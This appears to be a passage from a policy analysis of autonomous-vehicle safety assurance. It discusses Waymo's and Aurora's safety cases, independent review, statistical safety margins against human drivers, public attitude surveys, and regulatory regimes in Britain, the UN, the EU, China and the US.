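Waymo did not publish its numerical targets in the guidelines. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators must first agree on which measures to use. Without the targets, outsiders can see that Waymo checks sensible things but not how hard the checks are to pass. If Waymo had published a limit for illegal passes per school bus encounter, Austin's school district could have used its bus cameras to help check whether Waymo met it.

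### Aurora's trucks

Aurora made completing its safety case a condition of launching driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston. It told investors that the case was 97 per cent closed at the end of October 2024. The company closes a claim by supplying evidence for it or accepting the remaining risk. The percentage is a poor guide to how much danger remained, because the hardest claims may be the last to close.

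The company launched the service in 2025. Transport Topics' *Aurora Debuts First Driverless Trucking Service in US* reports that by then its trucks had completed just over 1,200 driverless miles, as well as years of supervised testing. Even at the city crash rate in the IIHS study, human drivers would have had only about 0.005 police-reported crashes over 1,200 miles. The decision to remove the driver therefore depended almost entirely on the safety case and the supervised testing that supported it.

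Aurora writes a separate safety case for each use. When a person supervises the truck, the case includes claims about hiring and training that person. Without a supervisor, the case omits those claims, and the truck must handle whatever the supervisor would have handled. For example, it must detect a burst tire and pull over safely.

Part of the evidence came from simulations of fatal crashes that happened on the Dallas–Houston route between 2018 and 2022. In 29 of them, a truck started the crash and Aurora's system could have been driving it. Aurora concluded that its system would have prevented all 29. As with Waymo's reconstructions in Arizona, replacing the driver who started the crash is an easier test than replacing another driver involved in it.

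Aurora says its Safety Review Board can approve, restrict or postpone operations. The board consists of senior leaders and executives, so Aurora's rule that the safety case must close before launch is firmer than Waymo's overall judgement only if they are reluctant to accept open risks. An assessor can check this by counting the risks they accepted in the weeks before launch.

### Who checks the developer's case

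The developer knows the system best, but it also wants to launch, and people who write an argument for safety tend to look for evidence that supports it. Waymo tries to limit this confirmation bias by having safety experts who did not develop or run the evaluation methods write the argument. The methods' owners check the draft for accuracy, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) describes a further step, the Case Credibility Assessment, in which Waymo examines whether its acceptance criteria, indicators and arguments are reasonable.

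These arrangements should catch honest mistakes, but they are less likely to overcome pressure that everyone in the company shares, such as a promised launch date.

Both companies have also hired outsiders. TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, spent several months auditing Waymo's safety case and remote assistance programmes, and Waymo (2025) announced the completed audits in November. Two months later, a remote assistant gave the wrong answer about the bus in Austin. Auditors of a programme look at matters like procedures and training and cannot vouch for every answer, so one error does not discredit the audit, but it shows why an assessor also needs the assistants' actual error rate.

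Edge Case, a safety consultancy, reviewed Aurora's safety case for three months in 2026 and found it well structured, substantively in line with industry practice and actively maintained. Aurora hired the firm, and Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board of directors. Edge Case discloses this and says he has no part in selecting projects or influencing reports. The disclosure helps, but a regulator would have more reason to trust a reviewer it had chosen itself.

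The reviewers looked at the structure of the whole case and at a sample of claims they chose themselves. Sampling can easily miss a few bad claims. If five of 500 claims lacked proper support and a reviewer checked 50 at random, the reviewer would have a 59 per cent chance of finding none of the five. A reviewer can do better by checking every claim about hazards that could kill someone and sampling the rest.

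Secrecy limits what outsiders can check. Aurora's first published version of its framework showed only the top four levels of claims, well above most of the evidence. Developers have some good reasons for secrecy, since test results may reveal trade secrets and security details could help an attacker. They could still give the full case to an assessor in confidence and publish the limits, the accepted failures and the results in service. Op den Camp and de Gelder suggest that authorities check test reports and run spot checks. An assessor who picks the scenarios and keeps them secret until the day of the test can find out whether the car handles more than the developer's own tests.

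### Tracing behaviour in learned software

In conventional software, an engineer can point to the lines of code that make a car stop for a red light. A neural network learns from examples, and its behaviour comes from many numerical weights acting together. Nobody can point to the weights that make a car stop for a school bus, and retraining the network to recognise cyclists better could change how it recognises buses.

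Aurora combines learning with fixed rules in an approach it calls "Verifiable AI". It writes rules such as stopping at red lights into the system as "invariants" and trains the software on expert drivers' behaviour for the remaining choices. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that this approach helped Aurora close its safety case because engineers could examine the system's decisions.

This restores only part of the traceability. A rule that the car must stop for an extended stop arm works only if the software recognises the arm, and that recognition is learned. If the software misses the arm in one encounter in 2,000, the car may pass buses five times as often as the hypothetical limit allows without ever breaking the rule as engineers wrote it.

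For the learned part, the developer can trace a requirement to data and tests instead of code. The case would record which images of school buses the developer used to train the network, which separate images they used to test it, and how often it failed in each kind of light. After retraining, the developer would repeat every test, because nobody can tell from the weights which abilities have changed. This is weaker than proving a program correct, but it lets an assessor see that a network has never been tested on, for example, a small bus at dusk.

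### Finding a false assumption in service

Some assumptions will turn out to be false after launch, so each important one needs an indicator that would reveal the error. Aurora gives the example of hard braking. One sudden stop may have prevented a crash, but a rising rate of sudden stops suggests that something has changed, and engineers should investigate the cause.

Counting illegal passes is too slow a way to check the school bus branch. At the limit, a fleet with 2,000 encounters a week would average one pass every five weeks, so a single pass could be bad luck. The developer should still investigate it, but there are better indicators earlier in the chain of events. The developer could count how often the software proposes to move while the stop arm is out, even if another safeguard holds the car still. It could also have a second person review every answer that assistants give about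 school buses. If the assistants answer 40 questions a week and get one in 100 wrong, the reviewer would find the first error after two or three weeks on average.

The safety case should state in advance what happens when an indicator crosses its limit and who has the power to act. Otherwise managers will have to decide whether the warning matters while they have a financial reason to keep the fleet running. For a serious hazard, the default could be to keep the cars off school bus routes until engineers have fixed the fault and corrected the safety case.

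### When the record and the case disagree

A long, good record can partly make up for a weak safety case. If a system has driven millions of miles with few injuries, it evidently handles common dangers well, even if its developer cannot explain why. That could justify continuing the same service with the same software. It gives much less support for releasing a new version or expanding to a snowy city, and little assurance against a rare fault that affects every car at once.

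A strong safety case can make up for a short operating record, as Aurora's had to do. With strong prior confidence in the system's safety, the conservative Bayesian calculation required only about a quarter as many fatality-free miles. The safety case has to justify that confidence, and a small first deployment limits the harm if it doesn't.

But a bad safety record still counts against a system with a strong safety case. Suppose a developer predicts two injury crashes over 10 million miles, and the fleet has eight. If the prediction were right, the chance of eight or more would be about 1 in 1,000. The assessor should then doubt the crash prediction and other claims that rely on the same methods. If the same simulator produced the evidence that the cars stop for school buses, that claim needs checking again, even if no car has yet passed a stopped bus.

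## Setting how much safer the system must be

Once an assessor accepts that a system is safer than human drivers, someone has to decide whether it is safer by enough. Kalra and Groves's simulations at RAND supported allowing cars on the road when they were only 10 per cent safer. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, concluded from a survey that the public would tolerate cars four to five times as safe as human drivers. Families for Safe Streets, a group founded by people whose relatives had died or suffered serious injuries in crashes, sets the requirement at ten times in its June 2026 framework, *Safety First, Always*. Koopman also argues for requiring ten times, and for designing cars to be a hundred times as safe.

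A system *k* times safer causes 1/*k* of the harm, so one that is five times safer reduces harm by 80 per cent. The table shows how many of America's roughly 39,000 yearly road deaths would remain if such a system did all the driving.

| Margin | Deaths remaining | Who supports it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any gain, such as 10 per cent | 35,100 | Kalra and Groves | Ethics: more lives saved in total |
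| Five times | 7,800 | Liu and colleagues | Public acceptance |
| Ten times | 3,900 | Families for Safe Streets; Koopman | Ethics for the first; a hedge against uncertainty for the second |
| A hundred times | 390 | The same two, as a long-term goal and a design target | Ethics for the first; a hedge plus public expectations for the second |

Making a system five times safer than human drivers prevents 31,200 deaths a year, and making it ten times safer prevents another 3,900. The further improvement is worth pursuing, but it is a poor reason to keep a system off the road if it really is five times safer. The case for requiring a larger margin is stronger when the fivefold estimate is doubtful.

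### Where four to five times comes from

Liu and colleagues asked 499 residents of Tianjin, China, how acceptable they found a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people. They did not ask directly how much safer a driverless car should be. Half the residents judged the risks as those of ordinary traffic and half as those of driverless traffic. The researchers then compared the levels of risk that the same share of each group would accept. *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, by Liu, Wang and Vincent, later reported that half of the first group accepted 2.1 deaths per million people a year from human drivers, while half of the second accepted only 0.5 from driverless cars, a ratio of about four.

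The survey also produced a hundredfold figure, for the level of risk the researchers called "broadly acceptable" rather than "tolerable". Society for Risk Analysis' *Self-driving Cars Must Reduce Traffic Fatalities by at least 75%* (2018) reports that the world's traffic death rate, 17.4 per 100,000 people, was 350 times what half of the driverless group would accept. But it was also about 83 times what half of the other group would accept from human drivers, which means people rejected a risk they already live with. Dividing 350 by 83 gives the same factor of about four, so the hundredfold figure is mainly evidence that people accept very little risk of any kind in a questionnaire.

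When Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea, the ratio was 5.5 for deaths and 4.0 for injuries, compared with 4.7 and 2.4 in China. They also told 120 young Koreans that a self-driving taxi was five times as safe as the average driver. This group and another group asked about an ordinary taxi both rated the acceptability of a trip's risk at about 4.6 out of 10, but the first group was more afraid. The researchers did not test three times or ten times as safe, so five may be more than people need.

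The Chinese and South Korean samples were not representative, and few if any participants had ridden in a driverless car. The researchers say their model of tolerable risk is "not intended for immediate regulatory application", partly because a fourfold or fivefold safety requirement could lead to more deaths while developers worked to meet it.

### Overconfidence and distrust of machines

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, studied the reasons for such demands in three preregistered studies with 4,566 participants. In the first, only 11 per cent said they would ride in a driverless car that was 10 per cent safer than the average driver. The median participant believed that accidents would fall by 66 per cent if everyone drove as they did. People who rated their own driving more highly wanted a safer driverless car.

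Some of that confidence may be justified, since a few dangerous drivers raise the average crash rate. If a tenth of drivers caused half of all crashes, the other nine tenths would crash 44 per cent less often than average. The second study avoided this problem because its 896 American participants estimated what share of drivers they were safer than. Only half of drivers can be safer than the median driver, but the median answer was 76 per cent.

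Overconfidence does not fully explain why people want driverless cars to be so safe. In the third study, participants on average wanted a driverless car to be safer than 79 per cent of drivers, but a human driver to be safer than only 68 per cent. Psychologists call this kind of preference algorithm aversion. Shariff and colleagues also told half of the participants that most people overrate themselves. Those participants lowered their own ratings from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st and wanted less safety from human drivers, but the level they wanted from driverless cars did not clearly change.

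### The surveys of 2025 and 2026

Many Americans doubt that driverless cars are any safer than cars driven by people. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a May poll of 1,112 adult citizens, found that 65 per cent thought a car driven by an average person was safer to ride in, while 7 per cent chose a driverless car. When the comparison was with a car they drove themselves, the figures were 72 and 8 per cent. Confidence in their own driving therefore added only seven points to the share who thought a human driver was safer.

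For some people, no safety margin would be enough. *Robotaxis still not mainstream* (hi-tech.ua) reports a poll in which 32 per cent said they would choose a human driver even if robotaxis were cheaper and guaranteed to be safe. In an August poll of 1,002 adults, YouGov (2025) found that 53 per cent would not be comfortable in a driverless taxi under any circumstances.

Robotaxis have more support where they already operate. Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* describes a survey of more than 3,000 consumers. Inside Waymo's service areas, 52 per cent thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34 per cent elsewhere. Bishop's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports a February Pew Research Center poll of 5,119 adults, in which 71 per cent said they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car. Of those who had already ridden in one, 40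 per cent would be extremely or very comfortable doing so, compared with 5 per cent of those who had not.

These gaps may not mean that experience changes minds. Waymo operates in large cities, and Marist Poll (2025) found that 31 per cent of big-city residents were very likely to try a self-driving taxi, against 14 per cent in suburbs and 3 per cent in small towns. People who like the idea are also more likely to take a ride. Surveying the same people before and after a launch would help separate these explanations.

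### A margin to cover errors

Koopman argues for a large margin, first because the human benchmark and the developer's forecast of its own crash rate may be wrong. He thinks such errors could easily reduce the margin by a factor of ten, so a team that aims for a car 100 times safer than a human driver might end up with one ten times safer. The remaining factor of ten allows for the public's high expectations, lawsuits over defects and the bad luck of an early crash.

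Other branches of engineering routinely use safety factors, and a factor of two is common for well-understood designs. A builder can make a beam stronger by adding steel, but adding code to a driving system usually adds defects, so the developer has to get the safety margin from better driving and better evidence.

Suppose a developer estimates that its system is five times safer than human drivers, with 0.6 injury crashes per million miles against a benchmark of 3. That benchmark could be three times too high, since the two published benchmarks for San Francisco differ by more than that. If the true human rate is 1, the system is only 1.7 times safer. Unfamiliar conditions, such as a first winter, might also double the system's rate to 1.2, which is 20 per cent higher than the human rate.

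If both errors were at their worst, the system would need an estimated safety margin of six times (3 × 2) just to match human drivers. If the estimate were ten times, the system would actually be about 1.7 times safer than they are.

Both errors are unlikely to be that bad at once. Suppose the factors of three and two are 95 per cent limits, the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, and their logarithms follow a normal distribution. The errors combine to a factor of about 3.7, and the system has less than a 1 per cent chance of being worse than human drivers. This estimate is too generous, since unfamiliar conditions seldom make driving safer. If they were certain to double the crash rate, that chance would be about 5 per cent.

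The extra margin for uncertainty should therefore shrink as the evidence improves. If local data cut the possible benchmark error from a factor of three to 1.5, the worst-case requirement would fall from sixfold to threefold. A fixed tenfold rule doesn't reward developers for better measurement. Assessors should also avoid counting the same uncertainty twice. A developer that reports the low end of a confidence interval has already allowed for chance, but not for an inaccurate benchmark.

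A safety margin on ordinary crashes gives little protection against a common-cause failure. The hypothetical fleet described earlier has one ordinary fatal crash a year and a one-in-ten chance each year of a common-cause failure that causes 50 more. Making the ordinary crashes ten times rarer would reduce the fleet's average only from 6 fatal crashes a year to 5.1, which is still more than the 4.4 human drivers would have.

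### The Gain and Guard rule

The rule from Families for Safe Streets sets two requirements that a system must meet before full-scale commercial deployment. "Gain" requires at least a tenfold reduction in fatality, injury and crash rates, averaged across all authorised operational design domains and weighted by how much the system drives in each. "Guard" forbids a higher rate than human drivers' in any single domain. Without Guard, a fleet could qualify even if it crashed 50 per cent more often than human drivers in heavy rain. If 3 per cent of its miles were in heavy rain and it crashed one-twentieth as often as human drivers on the rest, its average crash rate would still be nearly 11 times lower than theirs, assuming human drivers crash equally often in both conditions.

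Marco Conner, the group's policy counsel, defends the tenfold figure in Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*. He compares the "safer than humans" test to judging a new seat belt by whether it works as well as no belt, and wants the requirement to rise towards a hundredfold. But nobody would ban a belt that prevented half of deaths because a better one was possible. His comparison is a good argument for raising the requirement over time, but a weaker one for starting with a high requirement. The framework partly allows for this by suggesting margins of two and four times for supervised pilot projects.

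Andrew Miller, who contributed to the framework, argues in Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* (2026) that the tenfold standard is achievable because Waymo already meets it. He cites Waymo's 94 per cent reduction in serious-injury crashes and 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes. The first is nearly a seventeenfold improvement, but the second is less than sixfold. The rule covers both, so read literally, it would exclude Waymo. On Waymo's data to June 2026, a tenfold reduction would allow about 102 injury crashes, and its cars had about 183. Of those, 88 were front-to-rear crashes, in most of which another driver probably ran into the Waymo. If that number stayed the same, the other 95 would have to fall to about 14 to meet the standard.

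Based on the human rate in the IIHS data, a fleet would have to drive about 1.4 billion miles without a fatal crash to prove a tenfold reduction in such crashes. A fleet that was exactly ten times safer would have only a 5 per cent chance of doing so. The assessor would have to estimate this part of the Gain test from less severe crashes and the safety case.

Guard is harder to measure because it divides the driving record into domains, which leaves fewer miles in each. Three cities, each split by day and night and by dry and wet weather, make 12 domains. The table uses the zero-event formula with Waymo's benchmarks and, for fatal crashes, the IIHS rate. It assumes that human crash rates are the same in every domain.

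| Harm | Clean miles needed in one domain | Clean miles needed in all 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes | 0.8 million | 10 million |
| Serious or fatal crashes | 14 million | 168 million |
| Fatal crashes | 136 million | 1.6 billion |

A regulator could enforce Guard for injuries. Within two million miles in a domain, a fleet with Waymo's injury rate would have about an 85 per cent chance of showing that it was better than human drivers, even allowing for a crash or two. For deaths, the result would depend on who had the burden of proof. No developer could qualify if it had to show that its fleet was no worse than human drivers in every domain, and regulators could almost never act if they had to show that a fleet was worse.

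Small domains produce false alarms, as small groups of road users do. Suppose human drivers would average half an injury crash in each of the 12 domains over the distance the fleet has driven there. A single crash in one domain would then make the fleet look twice as dangerous as human drivers in that domain. A fleet ten times safer in every domain would still have a 45 per cent chance of at least one such result.

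Miller recognises the problem and proposes judging each domain by injuries, crashes, insurance claims and unlawful driving. He also wants states to agree in advance on a shared list of domains and on minimum sample sizes. That would make Guard usable and stop a developer from hiding poor driving on wet nights inside a broad category such as "city streets". It would not reveal whether risk had shifted from some people to others within a domain, so the framework separately requires systems to detect people equally well whatever their skin tone, age, body type or mobility device.

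### Should regulators follow public demand?

Shariff and colleagues attribute the demand for extreme safety largely to bias, and warn that this demand could delay life-saving technology. Liu, Wang and Vincent think regulators have to take the demand seriously, because people may overreact to crashes by self-driving cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers, and then refuse to use them. Both views can be right, because people want a safety margin for several reasons.

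Some of the demand for a larger margin comes from factual mistakes, which don't justify one. Someone who opposes robotaxis in Phoenix only because she thinks the average driver there injures fewer people is probably wrong, and independent data would answer her better than a stricter rule. Pointing out how badly people drive may not help much. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement*, analysed a national Pew sample and found that people who worried more about dangerous driving nearby rated AI drivers slightly higher but were less enthusiastic about AI in general, and that the two effects nearly cancelled out.

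Doubt about the developer's estimate is reasonable, but a hedge already accounts for it. Multiplying that hedge by four because the public shares the doubt would count the doubt twice.

Other demands reflect values. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment in which people preferred a vaccine with a 2 per cent chance of failing to one with a 1 per cent chance of failing and a 0.01 per cent chance of causing harm. They accepted 100 extra failures to avoid one injury caused by the vaccine. Someone can believe that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it without miscalculating the risks. But anyone who applied such a strong preference consistently would also have to reject airbags, which occasionally injure people.

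Passengers can act on such values themselves, since anyone who won't ride in an autonomous car until it is five times safer than a human driver can take a taxi with a driver. Their reluctance is no reason to stop other people from riding. But pedestrians and other drivers can't choose which cars they share the road with. In a 2026 survey by the University of Texas at Austin, three in four Americans said communities should have a say in how AI is used in transportation. A city that had seen the evidence could legitimately require a fivefold reduction in harm to people outside the car, even if the evidence alone would justify requiring only a twofold reduction, provided it also told residents how many more of them human drivers would injure in the meantime.

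## Authorising the system and watching it in service

None of the governments discussed here requires driverless cars to be a set number of times safer than human drivers, such as five or ten, before allowing them on the road. Most compare the car with a careful driver, ask whether any unreasonable risk remains, or do both, and then leave officials to judge the developer's evidence. The British government has explained its choices in the most detail.

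### The British system

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act received Royal Assent on 20 May 2024, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) describes the checks the Act sets up. In type approval, officials check a vehicle against technical standards and examine its manufacturer's safety processes. The Secretary of State for Transport then decides whether to authorise it. To be authorised, the vehicle must have a feature that is intended to drive it without human control or monitoring and can do so safely and legally.

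After launch, a company is responsible for how the vehicle drives, and a separately licensed operator for journeys where nobody aboard can take control. The government can demand safety data, fine companies, and suspend or withdraw an authorisation. Independent investigators look into incidents, and the Secretary of State must report every year on how the national fleet has performed.

The meaning of "safely" comes from a statement of safety principles, which the department published in draft on 17 June 2026. Under the Act, the statement must aim to ensure that:

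- authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers;
- British roads are safer with these vehicles than they would be without them.

The aim for the roads as a whole is a positive risk balance, which depends on the amount of travel as well as on crashes per mile. If cheap rides added enough travel to cancel the safety gain per mile, the policy would miss this aim even if every car drove carefully.

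The comparison with human drivers also gets harder to pass as ordinary driving gets safer. The government wants to cut deaths and serious injuries on the roads by 65 per cent from their 2022–24 level by 2035. If it did so without driverless cars and traffic stayed the same, a car that causes half the serious harm per mile of the average driver in 2022–24 would cause about 43 per cent more than the average driver in 2035 (0.5/0.35). An authorisation that made sense in 2028 might therefore need review in 2035.

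### A careful driver instead of an average one

The Law Commissions, which reviewed the law before the Act, consulted on whether a driverless car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted driverless cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they otherwise disagreed. When the previous government proposed the competent and careful driver standard, 56 per cent of respondents supported it and 39 per cent opposed it.

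The Act would allow ministers to demand more than the safety of a careful human driver, but the draft sets the standard at "equivalent". The department points out that an average driver may be drunk, tired or distracted, so a system that matches a careful driver is already safer than the average one. It also argues that nobody has defined a higher standard, that international rules use the careful driver too, and that extra requirements would delay the safety benefits. Some respondents called the standard unambitious for machines that never tire. Research by DG Cities suggested that a higher standard could significantly increase public support.

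The department's complaint about definitions applies almost as well to the standard it chose, "careful and competent". Participants in its workshops found the phrase somewhat ambiguous, and respondents listed many of the same behaviours for careful drivers as for better ones. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete definition for automated lane-keeping systems, under which a careful driver is someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. An assessor could test such drivers in the same situations as the system and compare the results.

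### Shared risk and human data

Principle 6 of the draft requires self-driving vehicles to improve road safety for all, "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The draft does not define "disproportionate". Suppose, as in Goodall's case, that a fleet kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. A developer could call the increase proportionate because the fleet saves ten car occupants for each additional pedestrian killed. Pedestrians could answer that the increase is disproportionate because it falls entirely on them.

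The department's commentary favours the pedestrians because it rules out any overall improvement in safety that makes a group less safe. The principle itself would permit some of the increases in risk that the commentary rules out. Ministers should resolve this discrepancy before a developer applies, preferably by stating how large an increase they would tolerate, for whom, and how they would measure it.

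Clinch and Chamberlayne, lawyers at the firm Stewarts, object to other soft wording. The draft requires vehicles to "seek to" minimise risk. The lawyers would require active steps, though they accept that this may be too ambitious at first. They also consider Principle 7's wording on being "considerate around" vulnerable people weaker than the careful-driver standard, and would extend the principle to people on scooters and other small vehicles that the Highway Code does not yet recognise.

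Principle 10 covers comparisons like those in Waymo's safety data. It requires the human data to come from comparable places and circumstances, and to sufficiently represent British drivers "who are unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". The principle matters most for a system only slightly safer than the average driver, because such a system could still be more dangerous than a careful driver.

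Developers will struggle to produce the data, because nobody records the miles that people drive while drunk or distracted. Distraction also comes and goes, so the same person may drive carefully in the morning and not in the evening. An estimate of careful drivers' crash rate will depend on assumptions about these miles, and developers should have to state those assumptions.

The department cites Waymo's figures as evidence that current systems are safer than the average driver, but notes that they come from one company and from outside Britain. Under the department's own Principle 10, a British application could use those figures as supporting evidence but could not rely on them alone.

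### Behaviours or numbers

All ten draft principles describe behaviour or design. For example, vehicles should obey traffic law, keep control, anticipate hazards, adapt to weather, behave predictably, respond to emergency services and stay within their design limits. Some participants in the earlier consultation and workshops wanted a numerical target instead, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or performance similar to the safest few per cent of human drivers.

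The department rejected numerical targets mainly because Britain has no driverless fleet large enough to test them. Crash records also arrive too late to inform a decision about launch, risk varies between roads, and some police forces have had trouble with their collision data. In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, the technology trade association TechUK supports the choice of behaviours and wants officials to judge them flexibly and in context.

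The argument about fleet size is strong for deaths but weaker for injuries. Suppose a pilot covers 3 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have on average about 11 injury crashes and 0.6 serious ones at the rates in Waymo's American benchmarks. A fleet with Waymo's record would have about two injury crashes, and human drivers would have that few only about one time in 1,000. But human drivers would have a better than even chance of no serious crashes, so a pilot without any would be weak evidence that the fleet was safer on that measure. If British streets have fewer injuries per mile than the American ones in the benchmarks, the pilot would have to run longer.

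Testing an autonomous system's behaviour can miss rare faults. A human driving test works because someone who handles one junction well will probably handle the next, but a machine can drive well for hours and then misread a situation that no person would. If a fault appears once in 1,000 hours, an assessor who watches the car for 20 hours has a 98 per cent chance of missing it. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would encounter it about ten times a day.

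The department reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as careful drivers and the roads will become safer. This reasoning ignores common-cause failures and extra travel, which an examiner cannot see by watching one car. Ministers could use the annual report to test it, but only if they decide beforehand what result would count as failure. They could keep numbers out of the entry test, for the reasons they give, and still publish limits for injury crashes and traffic violations before the first fleet launches. Without such limits, the same ministers who authorised the fleet would decide afterwards whether its record was good enough.

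The rules are not yet in force. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and techUK reports that Parliament must approve the final statement. It also reports that another consultation, on the wider framework, should follow around the turn of the year. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026) gives late 2027 as the government's expected date for the complete system. The statement leaves out cyber resilience and explainability, which the department plans to handle elsewhere. TechUK has asked for a public map showing where each concern is being handled, so that people do not mistake an omission for a lack of protection.

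### The United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first international rules for driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). They take two legal forms. Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 treaty whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 treaty that also includes the United States, and each member decides how much of it to put into national law.

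The United Nations (2026) notified Regulation 185's members on 30 July, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. It therefore cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

The rules require a system to be free from unreasonable risk and, "as a general concept", at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the January draft, explains that manufacturers must present a safety case, run a safety management system with internal and independent audits, record driving data, and report safety-relevant events after launch. Authorities can demand demonstrations or further tests. The draft contained general duties, such as the requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but no numerical performance limits.

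Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*. This suits a technology that nobody can test exhaustively, but it makes the result depend on the national authority's competence. An authority with few software engineers may accept a case that a better-staffed one would reject, and members of the 1958 treaty would then recognise the first authority's approval.

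Applicants may also define "careful" differently. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes proposed guidance that would let a manufacturer use a simulated reference driver, a list of behaviours or a mixture, and presumes no method is better. A system could therefore outperform one company's simulated driver but not another's that reacts faster. An assessor should ask each applicant for its model's reaction time and starting speed, and test the system against a stricter model.

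Governments expect to revise the rules. In November 2026 seven parties, including Britain, China, the European Union and the United States, proposed at least two rounds of amendments, with the last drafts due by January 2029. In the FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, Stefano Ammirati, the motoring federation's advocacy director, describes the rules as a beginning rather than "the definitive validation" of the technology.

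### The European Union

The European Union has had a law for fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, since 2022. Before anyone can sell a type of vehicle, a national authority must audit the manufacturer's safety management, test the system and approve the type. As first adopted, the regulation allowed no more than 1,500 cars of each type a year, which limited the harm a bad approval could do.

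The 2022 text requires manufacturers to set their own limits on risk using accident data and the performance of careful drivers. Unlike the British draft, it also gives an indicative numerical limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 25 mph, that is one death per 250 million miles, or 0.4 per 100 million, well under half the rate for human drivers in the United States. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. Later amendments affect the current requirements, so a developer applying today would have to work from the current version.

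No developer could prove by driving before launch that its system meets the European figure. The zero-event formula would require about 30 million hours, or 750 million miles, without a death. The figure works as a design target, which the manufacturer divides among hazards and supports with analysis and simulation. The British objection that small fleets cannot confirm a number is therefore not decisive, because an assessor can hold the safety case to a number long before there is enough road data to test it. But the assessor has to check the analysis closely, since a developer can reach almost any predicted rate with generous enough assumptions.

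### China

China published its first mandatory safety standard for automated driving systems, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. It covers Level 3 systems, where a person must be ready to take over, and Level 4 systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new types of vehicle from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028.

SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* summarises the standard as requiring a system to be at least as safe as a competent, attentive human driver, without unreasonable risk to other road users. Compliance requires a review of the company, an audit of its safety dossier, and third-party tests in simulation, on a track and on the road. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology will enforce the standard by refusing type approval to vehicles that do not meet it. Third-party testing addresses a weakness in the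 American arrangements, where developers have chosen and paid their own reviewers.

*China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving* (Xiao and Ge, 2026) reports that a 17-page appendix sets out what the dossier must contain, and that regulators can review the company's safety system periodically after launch. Cui Dongshu, who leads a Chinese car industry association, told Xiao and Ge that the standard would help stop carmakers from treating customers as test subjects.

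*Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide compiled using language models and in consultation with experts in China, describes a draft traffic law published in August that would add further sanctions. The manufacturer would be responsible for traffic violations committed while the system was driving, unless it could prove that something else was to blame. Vehicles would have to pass a test of traffic-rule compliance, and authorities could order a manufacturer to suspend or stop using a dangerous system. The legislature had not passed the draft by 21 November 2026.

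The same guide describes an industry plan for 2026–2030 that aims for automated vehicles to "substantially exceed" human drivers in safety. China thus requires one level of safety for approval and sets a higher one as a goal for the industry. This allows a good system to be approved before it is excellent, but nothing in the plan's stated goal would force a company to keep improving after approval.

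### The United States

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and can then sell them without prior government approval. Those standards cover things like brakes and crash protection, but none yet sets a level of performance for the computer driver. Federal law therefore does not require a driverless car to outperform a human driver before it goes on sale. NHTSA intervenes afterwards, through investigations and recalls, if it finds an unreasonable risk.

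The agency relies mainly on the crash reports that developers must file under the Standing General Order. Since the 2025 change, developers no longer have to report many trivial contacts, so the agency loses some early warnings. A cluster of harmless bumps at one type of junction could reveal a fault before it injures someone.

In July 2026 NHTSA said it was accelerating work on federal performance standards for automated driving. Sidley notes that federal law requires such standards to be specific and objective, so a rule to drive like a careful person would probably not qualify. The agency is more likely to produce narrow tests, such as whether a vehicle stops for a school bus with its stop arm extended. Anyone can check the result of such a test, but developers can also train for the exact scenario. Varying the bus, the lighting and the position of a child would make that harder.

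Bills before Congress would require developers to have a safety case. According to Sidley, one of them, H.R. 7390, would also expand NHTSA's authority and aim to replace state rules with a federal framework. If Congress removed the states' powers before NHTSA had standards and enough staff to review safety cases, some cars would go on the road before any public official had examined them.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing autonomous vehicles with a safety driver, testing them without one, and deploying them. It examines them for unreasonable risk but does not require a comparison with human drivers. It can also restrict a fleet without withdrawing the permit, as it did with Waymo on the freeways.

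### The regimes compared

| Regime | Standard | Check before launch | Duties and sanctions after launch | Role of beating human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain (draft principles) | As safe as careful and competent drivers; safer roads overall | Type approval, then authorisation by the Secretary of State | Annual fleet report, data demands, fines, suspension | Necessary |
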